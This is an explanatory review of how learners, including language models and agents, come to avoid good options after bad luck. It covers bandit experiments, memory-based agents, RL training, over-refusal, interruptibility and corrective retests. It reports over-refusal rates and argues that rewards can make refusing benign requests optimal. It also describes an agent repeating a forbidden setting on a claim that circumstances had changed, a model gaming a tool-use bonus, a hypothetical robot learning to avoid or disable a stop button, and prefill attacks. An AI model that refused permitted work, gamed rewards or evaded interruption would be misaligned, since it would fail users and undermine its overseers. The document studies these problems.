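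The Iowa Gambling Task comes closer because it mixes gains with occasional penalties. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which are profitable in the long run. According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models from several companies scored near the optimum, but how often a deck brought a penalty affected their choices more than it affected people's. People also divided their choices more evenly between the two profitable decks. Frequent penalties may therefore lead models to avoid a good deck, but the models usually still had another good deck to draw from.

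Rare losses may have less influence. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that both models and people gave rare events too little weight in repeated choices.

### Why do models get stuck?

Greedy choice explains some of these results. Schmied and colleagues found that the largest Gemma model favoured the best of the few actions it had tried. GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like a greedy learner when the prompt listed each button's average. With the plain prompt, it chose the button with the highest average in only 52 per cent of rounds, yet got stuck about as often. GPT-4 and a greedy learner can therefore fail at similar rates for different reasons.

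Another possibility is that models summarise a long history badly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by keeping the hint and the reasoning but replacing the averages with a raw list of results. Suffix failures rose from 3 to 12 per cent, or from about one run in 40 to about five in 40. But GPT-4 still failed in six runs out of ten when it had the averages without the hint or the reasoning, so good summaries alone are not enough.

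A model may also prefer or avoid an action because of its name, before it has seen any results. Austin and colleagues labelled actions "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and in some runs gave the label "Highest" to the worst one. In those runs, Qwen3 scored between 0.71 and 0.90 and OLMo between 0.79 and 1, on a scale where 0 means always taking the best action and 1 means always taking the worst. These labels affected Gemini less, but it scored 0.56 when misleading descriptions of clothes replaced them.

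Position also affects models' choices, but it can't explain all of them. Wang, Ward and Zhang found that models almost always chose Planet X first but didn't always stay with it. At the settings the researchers highlight, Gemini's choices were split 61 to 39 between the planets and DeepSeek's 50 to 50, and most runs stuck largely to one planet. Early results probably decided which planet, as they would for a greedy learner. The smallest Gemma model followed a cruder pattern: when one action filled most of the history, it chose that action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the rewards it had produced.

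The runs may also be too short for exploration to be worthwhile. In the task with two helpers, picking one at random and keeping it loses an average of 2.5 correct answers in 50 rounds. Trying each helper five times and then keeping the one with the better record still loses about 2.0. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the plain prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, although half its runs got stuck. Over 500 rounds it fell well behind UCB, so getting stuck loses little reward in a short run but still happens in a longer one.

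*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against this explanation. Models had a limited number of queries to find the best point in a hidden landscape. In one task, the landscape was a tree whose good branches began with low rewards and whose bad ones began with high rewards. With 60 queries, a simple rule that mixed exploration with following good results reached 97 per cent of the maximum, while GPT-5 reached 77 per cent. This shows that 60 queries were enough for exploration to improve the result.

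GPT-5 did better when the researchers split its queries among several separate runs and kept the best result. Mei and colleagues analysed the same remedy for policy-gradient learners. Replacing the history with periodic summaries also helped the models. However, these tasks involve no chance, so they test premature commitment without the bad luck that starts the hot stove effect.

Models may also fail to act on their own correct reasoning. In the experiments by Schmied and colleagues, Gemma's reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, yet it took the greedy action in roughly six out of ten of those cases. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a related decision, whether to consider new rules when the current ones fail. Marking the failures in the prompt had almost no effect, but stating how much the model could expect to gain per round made every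 model more likely to consider new rules. The models therefore seem to respond to the value of exploring when the prompt states it, but not to work it out from a list of failures.

### Agents that keep a record of failures

A model normally loses what it learned from its prompt when the conversation ends, including any avoidance. But agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools, often save notes for later tasks, and these notes can carry avoidance from one conversation to the next.

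Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this directly in a preregistered study of 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools and a log of hundreds of earlier runs, in which the better tool had succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent. In the latest run, the better tool failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log and chose a tool.

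One more failure should barely matter for a tool that has succeeded in 209 of 240 runs, since it lowers the average from 87.1 to 86.7 per cent. The models knew about the failure in both cases, yet they chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time with the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4 per cent with an irrelevant note instead.

The models differed widely, which the average doesn't show. The table shows how often the most affected models chose the worse tool. In the third column, the instruction for writing lessons also told the model to judge whether its decision had been sound given what it knew beforehand. In the fourth, the instruction was the same after successes and failures, and the model could say that nothing needed to change.

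| Model | Lesson from the failure | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |

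Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this comparison, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna occasionally did.

Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool is broken, and half the logs didn't rule this out. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those logs but only 4 in the logs where failures were described as independent, and only this smaller effect is clearly a mistake. A lucky success with the worse tool barely affected later choices, so in this experiment bad luck misled the models more than good luck did.

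The experiment covers one choice after one lesson, so it doesn't show how long the avoidance would last. A working agent that avoids a tool because of a lesson would also get fewer new results that could contradict the lesson. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe another way an error can persist. A faulty rule shapes what an agent does, and the agent then derives new rules from the record of those actions, so deleting the original rule may not remove the error. In their tests, agents that saved only raw records beat agents that saved only derived rules in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The tests did not separate mistaken avoidance from other errors. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a precaution, an instruction not to write a failure lesson just because an appropriate action got an unhelpful response.

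Agents can also give up within a single task. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that models, GPT-5 in particular, often treated a temporary tool error as permanent instead of trying again.

But agents don't always avoid an option when they have a record of its failure. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a research agent repeated a failed training setting at least six times, although its written instructions said not to test it again. It justified the repeats by claiming that circumstances had changed. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that in one set of difficult tasks, agents failed to act on the correct stored information in 25 of 55 cases.

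Stored successes can also make an agent perform worse. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed how a tool worked without telling the agent. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience of the tool succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, but those that had used the old version succeeded in only 23 per cent. Even when the documentation was complete, experienced agents rarely looked at it before acting. Xu and colleagues did not test the opposite case, a tool that used to fail and now works.

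## Can training with penalties leave an AI system avoiding things it should do?

Deleting an agent's notes also removes any avoidance they caused, but training changes the model's weights, so avoidance learned in training tends to carry over into every later conversation. Training a language model with rewards and penalties shares the main feature of a bandit problem, which is that the trainer gets scores only for the answers the model produces. A good kind of answer can therefore become too rare to earn the scores that would bring it back. Experiments show that training can make useful behaviour disappear, but it is harder to show that missing feedback is the cause.

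### From actions to answers

Reinforcement learning for a language model repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the model samples several answers to each.
2. A program or another model scores every answer.
3. An update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The changed model samples answers to the next batch.

In bandit terms, the prompt is the situation, the model is the policy, and an action is a kind of answer, such as a refusal or a proof by contradiction. The kind of answer matters more than its exact wording because a model rarely produces the same long text twice.

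Suppose early penalties have cut one kind of answer to a chance of 1 in 100,000 per answer. A batch of 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each contains 16,000 answers, so the chance that this kind appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^16,000 ≈ 0.15

In the other 85 per cent of batches, the trainer gets no direct evidence about that kind of answer, and even a very large reward for it would have no effect.

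This avoidance may not last. A run of 200 such batches would contain about 32 examples, and good scores for those could start to raise the probability again. But if only one prompt in each batch calls for this kind of answer, the run contains 3,200 relevant answers, and the chance of seeing at least one example is about 3 per cent.

### When every answer in a group scores alike

Many developers use group-relative methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compare each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

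advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026, *F-GRPO*).

A model might nearly always refuse a harmless request, even though the trainer scores a refusal −1 and a helpful answer +1. If all 16 answers in a group are refusals, their average is also −1, so each has an advantage of 0. The advantages would still be 0 if a refusal scored −100. If one of the 16 answers is helpful, its advantage is +3.9 and each refusal's is −0.26, which pushes the model strongly towards helping. But if the model helps only once in 100,000 answers, only about one group in 6,250 contains a helpful answer.

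Removing the group average from the formula doesn't solve the problem. Under the plain policy gradient, penalizing the action the model nearly always takes changes the log-odds in proportion to the probability of the alternative action, which here is 1 in 100,000.

Groups with identical scores are common. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths, code and other reasoning tasks, and discarded groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. They kept only 41 per cent of the samples with 16 answers per prompt, and 62 per cent with 512.

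A group with mixed scores can still leave out a rare kind of good answer. Let μ be the chance that an answer is right, τ the chance that it is right and of the rare kind, and N the number of answers in the group. Plyusov and colleagues show that the chance of a group with mixed scores but no example of the rare kind is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The table applies this to a model that is right half the time and uses a rare but correct method once in 100 answers.

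| Answers per group | Chance of mixed scores | Chance of mixed scores without the rare method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49% |
| 8 | 99% | 92% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 72% |
| 512 | almost 100% | 0.6% |

In such groups, the update makes the sampled right answers more likely, and the rare method can lose probability without being penalised. The policy-gradient learner that kept receiving +1 from a safe action lost a better action in the same way. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them.

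### Do penalties or rewards make a model's answers less varied?

Researchers measure variety in this kind of training with pass@k, which counts how many problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of using a method in each answer, the method has a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 256 tries. If the chance per answer is 1 in 100,000, that falls to 0.3 per cent. When pass@256 falls, some solutions have therefore become much rarer, though they may not have vanished.

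Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of rewards and penalties in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 7,500 problems, with eight answers per problem. One version learned only from its right answers, which scored +1, and another learned only from its wrong answers, which scored −1. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder exam.

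| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with penalties alone improved single-try accuracy almost as much as the full method and preserved the model's range on MATH, while training with rewards alone reduced that range. The AIME exam has 30 problems, so the differences over 256 tries amount to only a few problems. The model's entropy stayed near its original level with penalties alone and fell quickly with rewards alone.

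Rewarding one answer takes probability from all the others, including other right ones, whereas penalising a wrong answer moves its probability to the alternatives, with more going to those that were already likely. The penalties also stop once the model stops making the mistake.

These results count against the simple idea that penalties make a model timid and rewards make it adventurous. But they come from maths problems, where a checker penalised only wrong answers. The bandit trap can occur only when a good kind of answer scores badly, and this experiment wasn't designed to produce that situation.

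Penalties can also favour refusals if refusing is already the most likely alternative. Suppose a model answers a question with a flawed method 60 per cent of the time, refuses 39 per cent of the time and uses a good method 1 per cent of the time. Under the gradient that Zhu and colleagues derive, more than 99 per cent of the probability that a small penalty takes from the flawed method goes to refusing. The good method's probability also rises, but its percentage increase is only a fifth of that for refusing. If the trainer gives refusals a neutral score, the model may end up refusing almost every time before it has tried the good method often enough to learn from it.

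Researchers still disagree about whether this training narrows what a model can do. Plyusov and colleagues cite work on both sides, including studies in which longer training let models solve problems they could not solve before. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising the average reward can put most of a model's probability on a single output, which is reasonable if the user needs one good answer but harmful if they need several.

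Training agents over several steps can produce a more severe loss of variety. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models on simple games, including a bandit task. Early in training, the models reasoned in varied ways about the bandit's options, but later they repeated fixed phrases. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. A greedy learner stuck in a simple bandit keeps earning a steady but lower payoff, so missing feedback about the other actions cannot fully explain this collapse. Wang and colleagues also found that updates to the weights were unstable.

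### A tool that a model stopped using

The closest match to the bandit trap comes from *Pixel Reasoner* by Su, Wang and colleagues (2025). They taught a vision model to zoom in on images and pick out frames from videos, then trained it with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model used these visual tools in about 55 per cent of its answers at the start of this second stage, but had stopped using them after 240 updates.

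Su and colleagues give two reasons. The model still used the tools poorly, so answers that used them scored worse than answers based on text reasoning alone. Many questions also didn't require the tools, so the model could answer them correctly without practising tool use.

They then repeated the training with a bonus for using a tool. The bonus was proportional to how far the model's current rate of tool use on that question fell below a target rate, so it shrank to zero once the model reached the target. Tool use still fell during the first 50 updates, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80 per cent. The final model scored higher than the one trained without the bonus on all four benchmarks, by 2.5 percentage points on average. The benchmarks counted right answers, not tool use, so giving up the tools had been a mistake.

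This trap can occur without bad luck. In a plain bandit, an action's average payoff is fixed, but the visual tools became more useful with practice. Text reasoning was the better choice early on, but giving up the visual tools was a mistake because with practice they would have overtaken it. This resembles an action that improves while the learner is avoiding it, except that here the action improves only if the learner keeps taking it.

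The bonus also created a way to cheat. One version of the model had no early examples of how to recover from a failed tool call. It learned to call the tools, ignore their output and answer from text, which earned both the bonus and the reward for a right answer.

### Does missing feedback explain over-refusal?

A language model over-refuses when it declines requests it should have answered. The bandit trap could cause this, because penalties for harmful answers might teach the model to avoid harmless ones that resemble them. A model can also over-refuse simply because its reward favours caution.

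Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for answering a harmless request, −99 for answering a harmful one, and 0 for refusing. If it can't tell the two apart, it should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. Among requests with a 2 per cent chance of harm, it would refuse 98 harmless ones for every two harmful ones. A tester would count 98 over-refusals, but answering all 100 requests would give an average reward of −1. Refusing is therefore correct under this reward, and a developer who wants fewer over-refusals has to change the reward or help the model distinguish the requests.

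Other rewards cause the opposite fault. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* points out that scoring a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0 encourages models to guess, because declining also scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure.

Sampling many more answers per prompt, with the reward unchanged, could distinguish the two explanations. If the bandit trap causes over-refusal, the extra sampling should reduce it, because the model would occasionally help and earn a good score. If the reward favours refusing, the model would keep refusing, because refusing would still score best.

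Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning tasks. They started from a model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 training steps with 16 answers per prompt. They kept training one copy with 16 answers per prompt and another with 512, and scored both for correctness.

| Training after the stall | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
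| 16 answers per prompt | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 answers per prompt | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 answers per prompt | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The extra sampling helped, so part of the stall came from too little exploration rather than from the reward. But the gain was small, and on some benchmarks neither version improved consistently. The two versions also differed in learning rate and in the number of prompts per step, so group size may not explain the whole difference. The experiment did not involve refusals.

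Developers' own tests suggest that newer models rarely refuse clearly harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of benign requests, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals clustered around chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Both explanations predict this, because on these topics harmful and harmless requests look alike and a trainer would penalise most answers.

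An average refusal rate can't show whether a model is stuck either. A rate of 0.23 per cent could mean that the model has the same small chance of refusing every request, or that it always refuses 23 kinds of request in 10,000. Only the second would leave the trainer with no helpful answers to those requests to reward.

Some results look like a trade-off, set by the reward, between refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. A model would change in this way if its developer gave more weight to preventing harm. The trade-off is not fixed, however, since Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates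 of any recent model.

Users may also see requests blocked for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Anthropic set a wide safety margin for the classifiers that screen for dangerous uses of Claude Fable 5.1, and it expects them to block some benign requests. More sampling during the model's training would not change this, because Anthropic chose the margin deliberately.

On this evidence, the reward and the safety margins explain over-refusal at least as well as the bandit trap does. The trap remains plausible for kinds of request that a model refuses almost every time, but these figures don't show that it has happened.

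### Where the bandit model misleads

Language models generalise more than a plain bandit learner because they use the same weights for every prompt. Nguyen (2025) reports in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that learning to solve some maths problems made correct solutions to others less likely. Avoidance can therefore spread to answers that no trainer penalised.

Shared weights can also undo avoidance. If the model earns good scores for answering one harmless chemistry question, it may become more willing to answer another that it has always refused. Zhu and colleagues found a related recovery in a second model, Qwen3-4B, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch off. With this mode on, the model solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH problems in one try. Training with penalties alone raised its score with the mode off to 94.0 per cent, whereas training on right answers alone did not improve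 that score. A model may therefore still have an ability in its weights that it doesn't use in one setting.

Developers can also add examples from outside the model's own samples, a source of good actions that a bandit learner doesn't have. In ordinary supervised training, the model learns to imitate a written answer, even one it would have produced only once in a million tries. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, the vision model used its tools in about 20 per cent of answers with only instructions in the prompt, and in about 55 per cent after training on written examples.

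A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can limit how rare an answer becomes, but training for reasoning often weakens this protection. Zhu and colleagues note that developers usually make the penalty very small or remove it. Liu and colleagues' method periodically resets the reference policy. If the new reference is a recent copy of the model, it will contain any avoidance the model has already learned.

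Most deployed models also have fixed weights, so they can't learn from an avoided action as a bandit learner eventually will if it has a small chance of trying it. If a model gives a helpful answer once in 100,000 requests, ten million requests will produce about 100 helpful answers without changing that rate. The model can still react to results within a conversation, but a lasting correction requires further training.

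### Interruption as punishment

A system can learn to avoid human intervention even if nobody intends the intervention as a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and carry it indoors. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching, 6 for sorting and 0 for an interrupted trip, and it rains half the time. The average reward for going outside is then 5, so the robot learns to stay in, although its designers wanted it to go out. A more capable robot might learn to disable the stop button.

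Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up with the policy that would be best without interruptions. They treat an interruption as a period in which someone else chooses the learner's actions and the rewards stay the same. Whether the learner comes to avoid interruptions then depends on how it updates its estimates.

Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ on this point. Both estimate an action's value from the immediate reward plus the value of a next action. Sarsa uses the next action the learner actually took, so if a person forced the robot indoors, the loss lowers its estimate for going outside. Q-learning uses the best next action available, whatever the robot was made to do, so the interruption does not lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa needs a modification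 to be safely interruptible.

The conditions include a finite number of states and actions, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The learner must also keep getting uninterrupted tries at every action in every state. Interruptions can become almost certain, but not too quickly. For example, on the nth visit to a state, the chance of exploring and the chance of escaping interruption can each shrink like 1/√n. The chance of both is then proportional to 1/n, which is enough for uninterrupted tries to keep happening. If each shrank like 1/n, the chance of both would be proportional to 1/n², and the robot might never again find out what happens when it stays outside.

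These proofs do not cover language-model training. Its usual methods reinforce the sequence of actions that took place, which makes them more like Sarsa in this respect. If an agent gets a score of zero whenever a person stops it, the update makes the steps that led there less likely, including harmless ones such as asking for approval. The danger is greater if the trainer adds a penalty for being stopped, because avoiding interruptions then increases the reward, and even Q-learning would learn to avoid them.

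### Lenders and employers

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. When such an organisation repeatedly retrains a model on the outcomes of its own decisions, it becomes a bandit learner whose safe action is to reject the applicant.

Suppose a lender earns 10 on each loan that a customer repays and loses 90 on each default, so it breaks even if 90 per cent repay. One group of applicants repays 95 per cent of the time, so lending to them earns an average of 5 per loan. If the lender makes 20 loans to this group and then stops if fewer than 90 per cent were repaid, it has a 7.5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the whole group from then on. If it makes 200 loans before deciding, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. The lender is therefore more likely to wrongly avoid small groups and newcomers, even if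 it applies the same rule to everyone.

Hiring can work the same way. Haupt and Narayanan cite research showing that tiny differences in how employers treat people early in their careers can have large effects later. They also warn that recommendation systems may stop showing unusual content after a few poor responses. Besides the optimism bonus, they propose giving more weight to results from actions the algorithm was unlikely to take. They prove that this removes the preference for safety in a problem with one safe action and one equally good risky action, provided the algorithm explores enough.

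The bandit account does not cover every unfair lending or hiring model. A model trained once on old records can copy past discrimination without making any choices. A lender may also learn about people it rejected if they borrow elsewhere and it can see whether they repaid. This has the same effect as showing people in an experiment the payoffs of the options they did not choose.

Mistaken refusals by a language model are easier to identify than mistaken rejections by a lender. A developer can read a refused request and often judge that answering it would have been harmless, whereas a lender can't tell from an application whether the person would have repaid.

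### When avoidance is the aim

Developers often want a model to permanently avoid some actions, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Penalties can make such answers rare but can't guarantee that the model never gives them.

The lack of feedback that keeps a mistaken avoidance in place also limits an intended one. Once the model stops producing a forbidden kind of answer in training, the trainer has nothing left to penalise, so the probability of such an answer may stop falling while it is still well above zero. If 3.2 million training answers contain no example, the trainer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate on those prompts is below about one in a million. At that rate, a model would produce about 1,000 forbidden answers in a billion.

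The rate may also be much higher on prompts unlike those in training. In a prefill attack, for instance, a user writes the beginning of the model's answer, so the model continues from a point it would rarely reach by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse overall than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks and to harmful system prompts (system prompts are the instructions that set up a conversation).

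Test results show the same limits. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent of requests that break its rules, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. It still failed on about one request in 80. The commentary on the Opus 4.5 system card reports 99.78 per cent for that model, or about one failure in 450.

A useful answer with a probability of one in 100,000 will be missing from most training batches. That probability is still too high for an answer that could cause a disaster, because a model may handle millions of requests. Where a single failure would be unacceptable, developers need a safeguard that does not depend on what the model has learned to avoid, such as withholding a dangerous tool or screening answers before anyone receives them.

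## How can mistaken avoidance be found and undone?

A learner that has wrongly stopped choosing a good action shows no sign of the mistake, because the safe action keeps giving the reward the learner expects. A developer therefore has to check how much evidence the learner has about each action it avoids.

### Finding suspicious avoidances

The developer needs to log how likely the learner is to take each action, how often it has tried that action and when it last did. The table shows three actions at round 100,000, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The last column gives a standard 95 per cent margin of error, which is √(1.84/n) for n tries.

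| Action | Average payoff | Tries | Last try | Average plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 10 | round 60 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.30 | 2,000 | round 8,000 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | 2,000 | round 99,900 | 0.33 |

A greedy learner treats all three as equally bad, but A could easily be better than a safe action that pays 0.5, so the developer should flag it. The developer should flag B only if payoffs may have changed since round 8,000. The margin is somewhat too narrow for this purpose, because learners tend to stop trying an action just after a run of bad luck.

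The log must include the probability of each action because the choices alone can't show whether waiting will help. Waiting will probably bring a new result soon if the learner takes A once in 1,000 rounds on average, but it never will if the probability of taking A is zero.

A flag means only that the evidence is weak. Once the learner stops trying A, its later results are equally likely whether A averages 0.3 or 0.7, so the developer can't tell the two cases apart by analyzing them. Banihashem and colleagues note that a learner either keeps taking an action forever, so that its estimate approaches the truth, or eventually stops getting information about it. Unless other actions provide information about A, the developer needs to have the learner try A again or get evidence from outside.

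### What a retest costs

Suppose a learner has stopped taking an action that has a 10 per cent chance of being good. A good action gives +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, so it averages +0.2. A bad one gives +1 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise, so it averages −0.2. The safe action always gives 0, and 10,000 rounds remain. If the learner keeps avoiding the action, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000, or 200.

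In a retest, the learner takes the action a fixed number of times and returns to it permanently if wins outnumber losses. The table shows each gain and loss weighted by its probability and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Tries in the retest | Chance of a wrong verdict | Expected gain, if the action is good | Expected loss, if it is bad | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 170 | 280 | −110 |
| 101 | 2% | 200 | 60 | +140 |
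| 401 | 0.002% | 200 | 70 | +130 |

The shortest retest is worse than none, because nine in ten such actions are bad and the learner takes back too many of the bad ones. The harm is smaller for a learner that keeps tracking results after it takes an action back, since it would drop most of the bad ones again. The retest with 101 tries is worthwhile if more than about 1,100 rounds remain.

How often to repeat the retest depends on whether payoffs change. After an action fails the 101-try retest, the chance that it is good falls from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and another retest would be expected to lose more than it gains. But if a bad action has a 1 per cent chance of becoming good in every 1,000 rounds, the chance that it is good is back near 10 per cent after 10,000 rounds. A second retest is then worth as much as the first, provided another 10,000 rounds remain.

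Lower stakes make a retest less harmful. A lender who earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 90 on each default can expect to lose 2,000 on 200 test loans if only 80 per cent of a group repay. Loans a tenth of the size would lose 200 and still show who repays, although people who repay a small loan may default on a large one. Similarly, a developer can sample a language model's answers to flagged requests in a test environment and have reviewers score them before any user sees them. If one real trial could be ruinous, a simulation may be the only acceptable retest, but its results are useful only if they carry over to real use.

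### Correcting the estimates

Haupt and Narayanan propose two changes to epsilon-greedy that counter its preference for safe actions. The first gives more weight to results that the learner was unlikely to see:

reweighted estimate = (1/n) × sum of (result / √probability of taking the action in that round)

where n is the number of tries. With two actions and ε at 0.1, a result from the action that currently looks worse has a probability of 0.05 and counts 4.5 times. A result from the favoured action has a probability of 0.95 and counts 1.03 times.

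Dividing by the square root of the probability exactly cancels the cause of the bias, which is that a gamble's total moves much more slowly below zero than above it. The reweighting makes the rare steps larger, so the total spreads equally fast on both sides. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to remove bias from an estimate, overcorrects. Haupt and Narayanan found in a simulation that it made the learner prefer the gamble. With ε fixed at 0.1, by the same reasoning as before, about 81 per cent of learners would prefer the gamble.

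Their proof that reweighting makes the learner indifferent requires:

- two actions that both average 0, one of them with a fixed payoff
- an exploration rate of t^(−1/2 + κ) in round t, with κ between 0 and 1/2

In the simulations, the correction failed when exploration shrank like 1/t, and also when a third action that always gave a reward of −1 was added. Exploring enough for the correction to work means trying the worse-looking action much more often. Over a million rounds, a learner with two actions tries that action at random about 1,100 times at the rate used in the simulations, t^(−0.49), compared with about seven times at 1/t.

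Reweighting can make the better action look worse when payoffs don't average 0. Suppose the safe action gives −1 and the risky one averages −0.5. At the probabilities above, the reweighted estimates are −1.03 for the safe action and −2.2 for the risky one. A designer can avoid this by subtracting the safe payoff from every result before reweighting. Reweighting doesn't help a greedy learner, because it took every action with probability 1 and so gives every result the same weight.

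The second change adds a bonus for uncertainty:

optimistic estimate = average result + ρ × √(ln t / n)

An untried action gets an infinite estimate, so the learner tries every action at least once. Haupt and Narayanan prove that if ρ is large enough and exploration shrinks to zero, the learner splits its choices equally among the best actions, however many there are and whatever their average. The bonus worked in simulations with ρ at 2 but not at 0.02. It also makes the learner spend more rounds on bad actions. With ρ at 2, the learner tries an action 0.2 worse than a known safe one about 1,400 times in a million rounds, for a total loss of about 280.

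Haupt and Narayanan tested both corrections only in simulated bandits. The bonus is easier to add to an existing system because it needs only a count of tries, while reweighting needs the probability of every past choice.

### A few optimistic choosers

When many users or copies of a system share their results, only some of them need to explore. Banihashem and colleagues study choosers who each have a probability q of being optimistic, while the rest may be greedy or even pessimistic. An optimist values each action at a point between √(η/n) and √(η_max/n) above its average. With two actions whose averages differ by Δ, regret over T rounds is at most of the order

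T × e^(−constant × η) × Δ(1 + ln(1/Δ)) + η_max/(qΔ)

The first part accounts for the chance that even the optimists stop taking the better action. The second is the reward lost while learning, which doubles if the share of optimists halves. With a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and η_max at 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, the second part is about 140 if everyone is an optimist and 2,800 if one in 20 is. A group that never takes the better action loses 100,000.

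The proof works because the optimists keep trying the better action until its average is reliable, and then the others follow the shared evidence. But the constants in the proof are large, so in this example the better action needs about 88,000 tries before the proof limits everyone else's mistakes. If one chooser in 20 is an optimist, the optimists alone would need about 1.8 million rounds to make that many tries. The theorem supports the idea of having a few explorers but doesn't establish how many a real system needs. It has been proved only for bandits, and the optimists take most of the losses from exploring.

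A developer can't rely on users to explore enough for themselves. Banihashem and colleagues (2026) study people who each make a short series of choices, and show that the group can permanently abandon the better action after little evidence. Suppose each person makes five choices, and everyone starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen the better action succeed once and fail twice. With positive probability, the whole group only ever tries that action at most nine times. The guaranteed minimum for this probability shrinks exponentially as each person's series gets longer, but the true rate is unknown. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that someone outside the group has to drive exploration.

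There are exceptions. If people lose nothing by trying an action, must choose one every turn, and care only about their best result, those who have already succeeded have no reason to prefer either action. Random tie-breaking then keeps both actions in use.

### Results of actions not taken

Feedback on the avoided action removes the cause of the problem. In the first gambler's-ruin example, a greedy learner abandons the good action forever in two-thirds of cases. If it sees in every round what reward the action would have given, the chance that the action's total is below zero is 1.7 per cent after 100 rounds and keeps falling. If it sees the result in one round out of 20, the chance falls to the same level after 2,000 rounds.

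The learner gives up no reward this way, but someone has to obtain the results of the avoided actions, such as a reviewer's verdict on a refused request or repayment records for people a lender rejected. Rejected applicants who found a loan elsewhere may also differ from those who didn't. The benefit depends on the learner using the information well, which people in the experiments on forgone payoffs did not always do.

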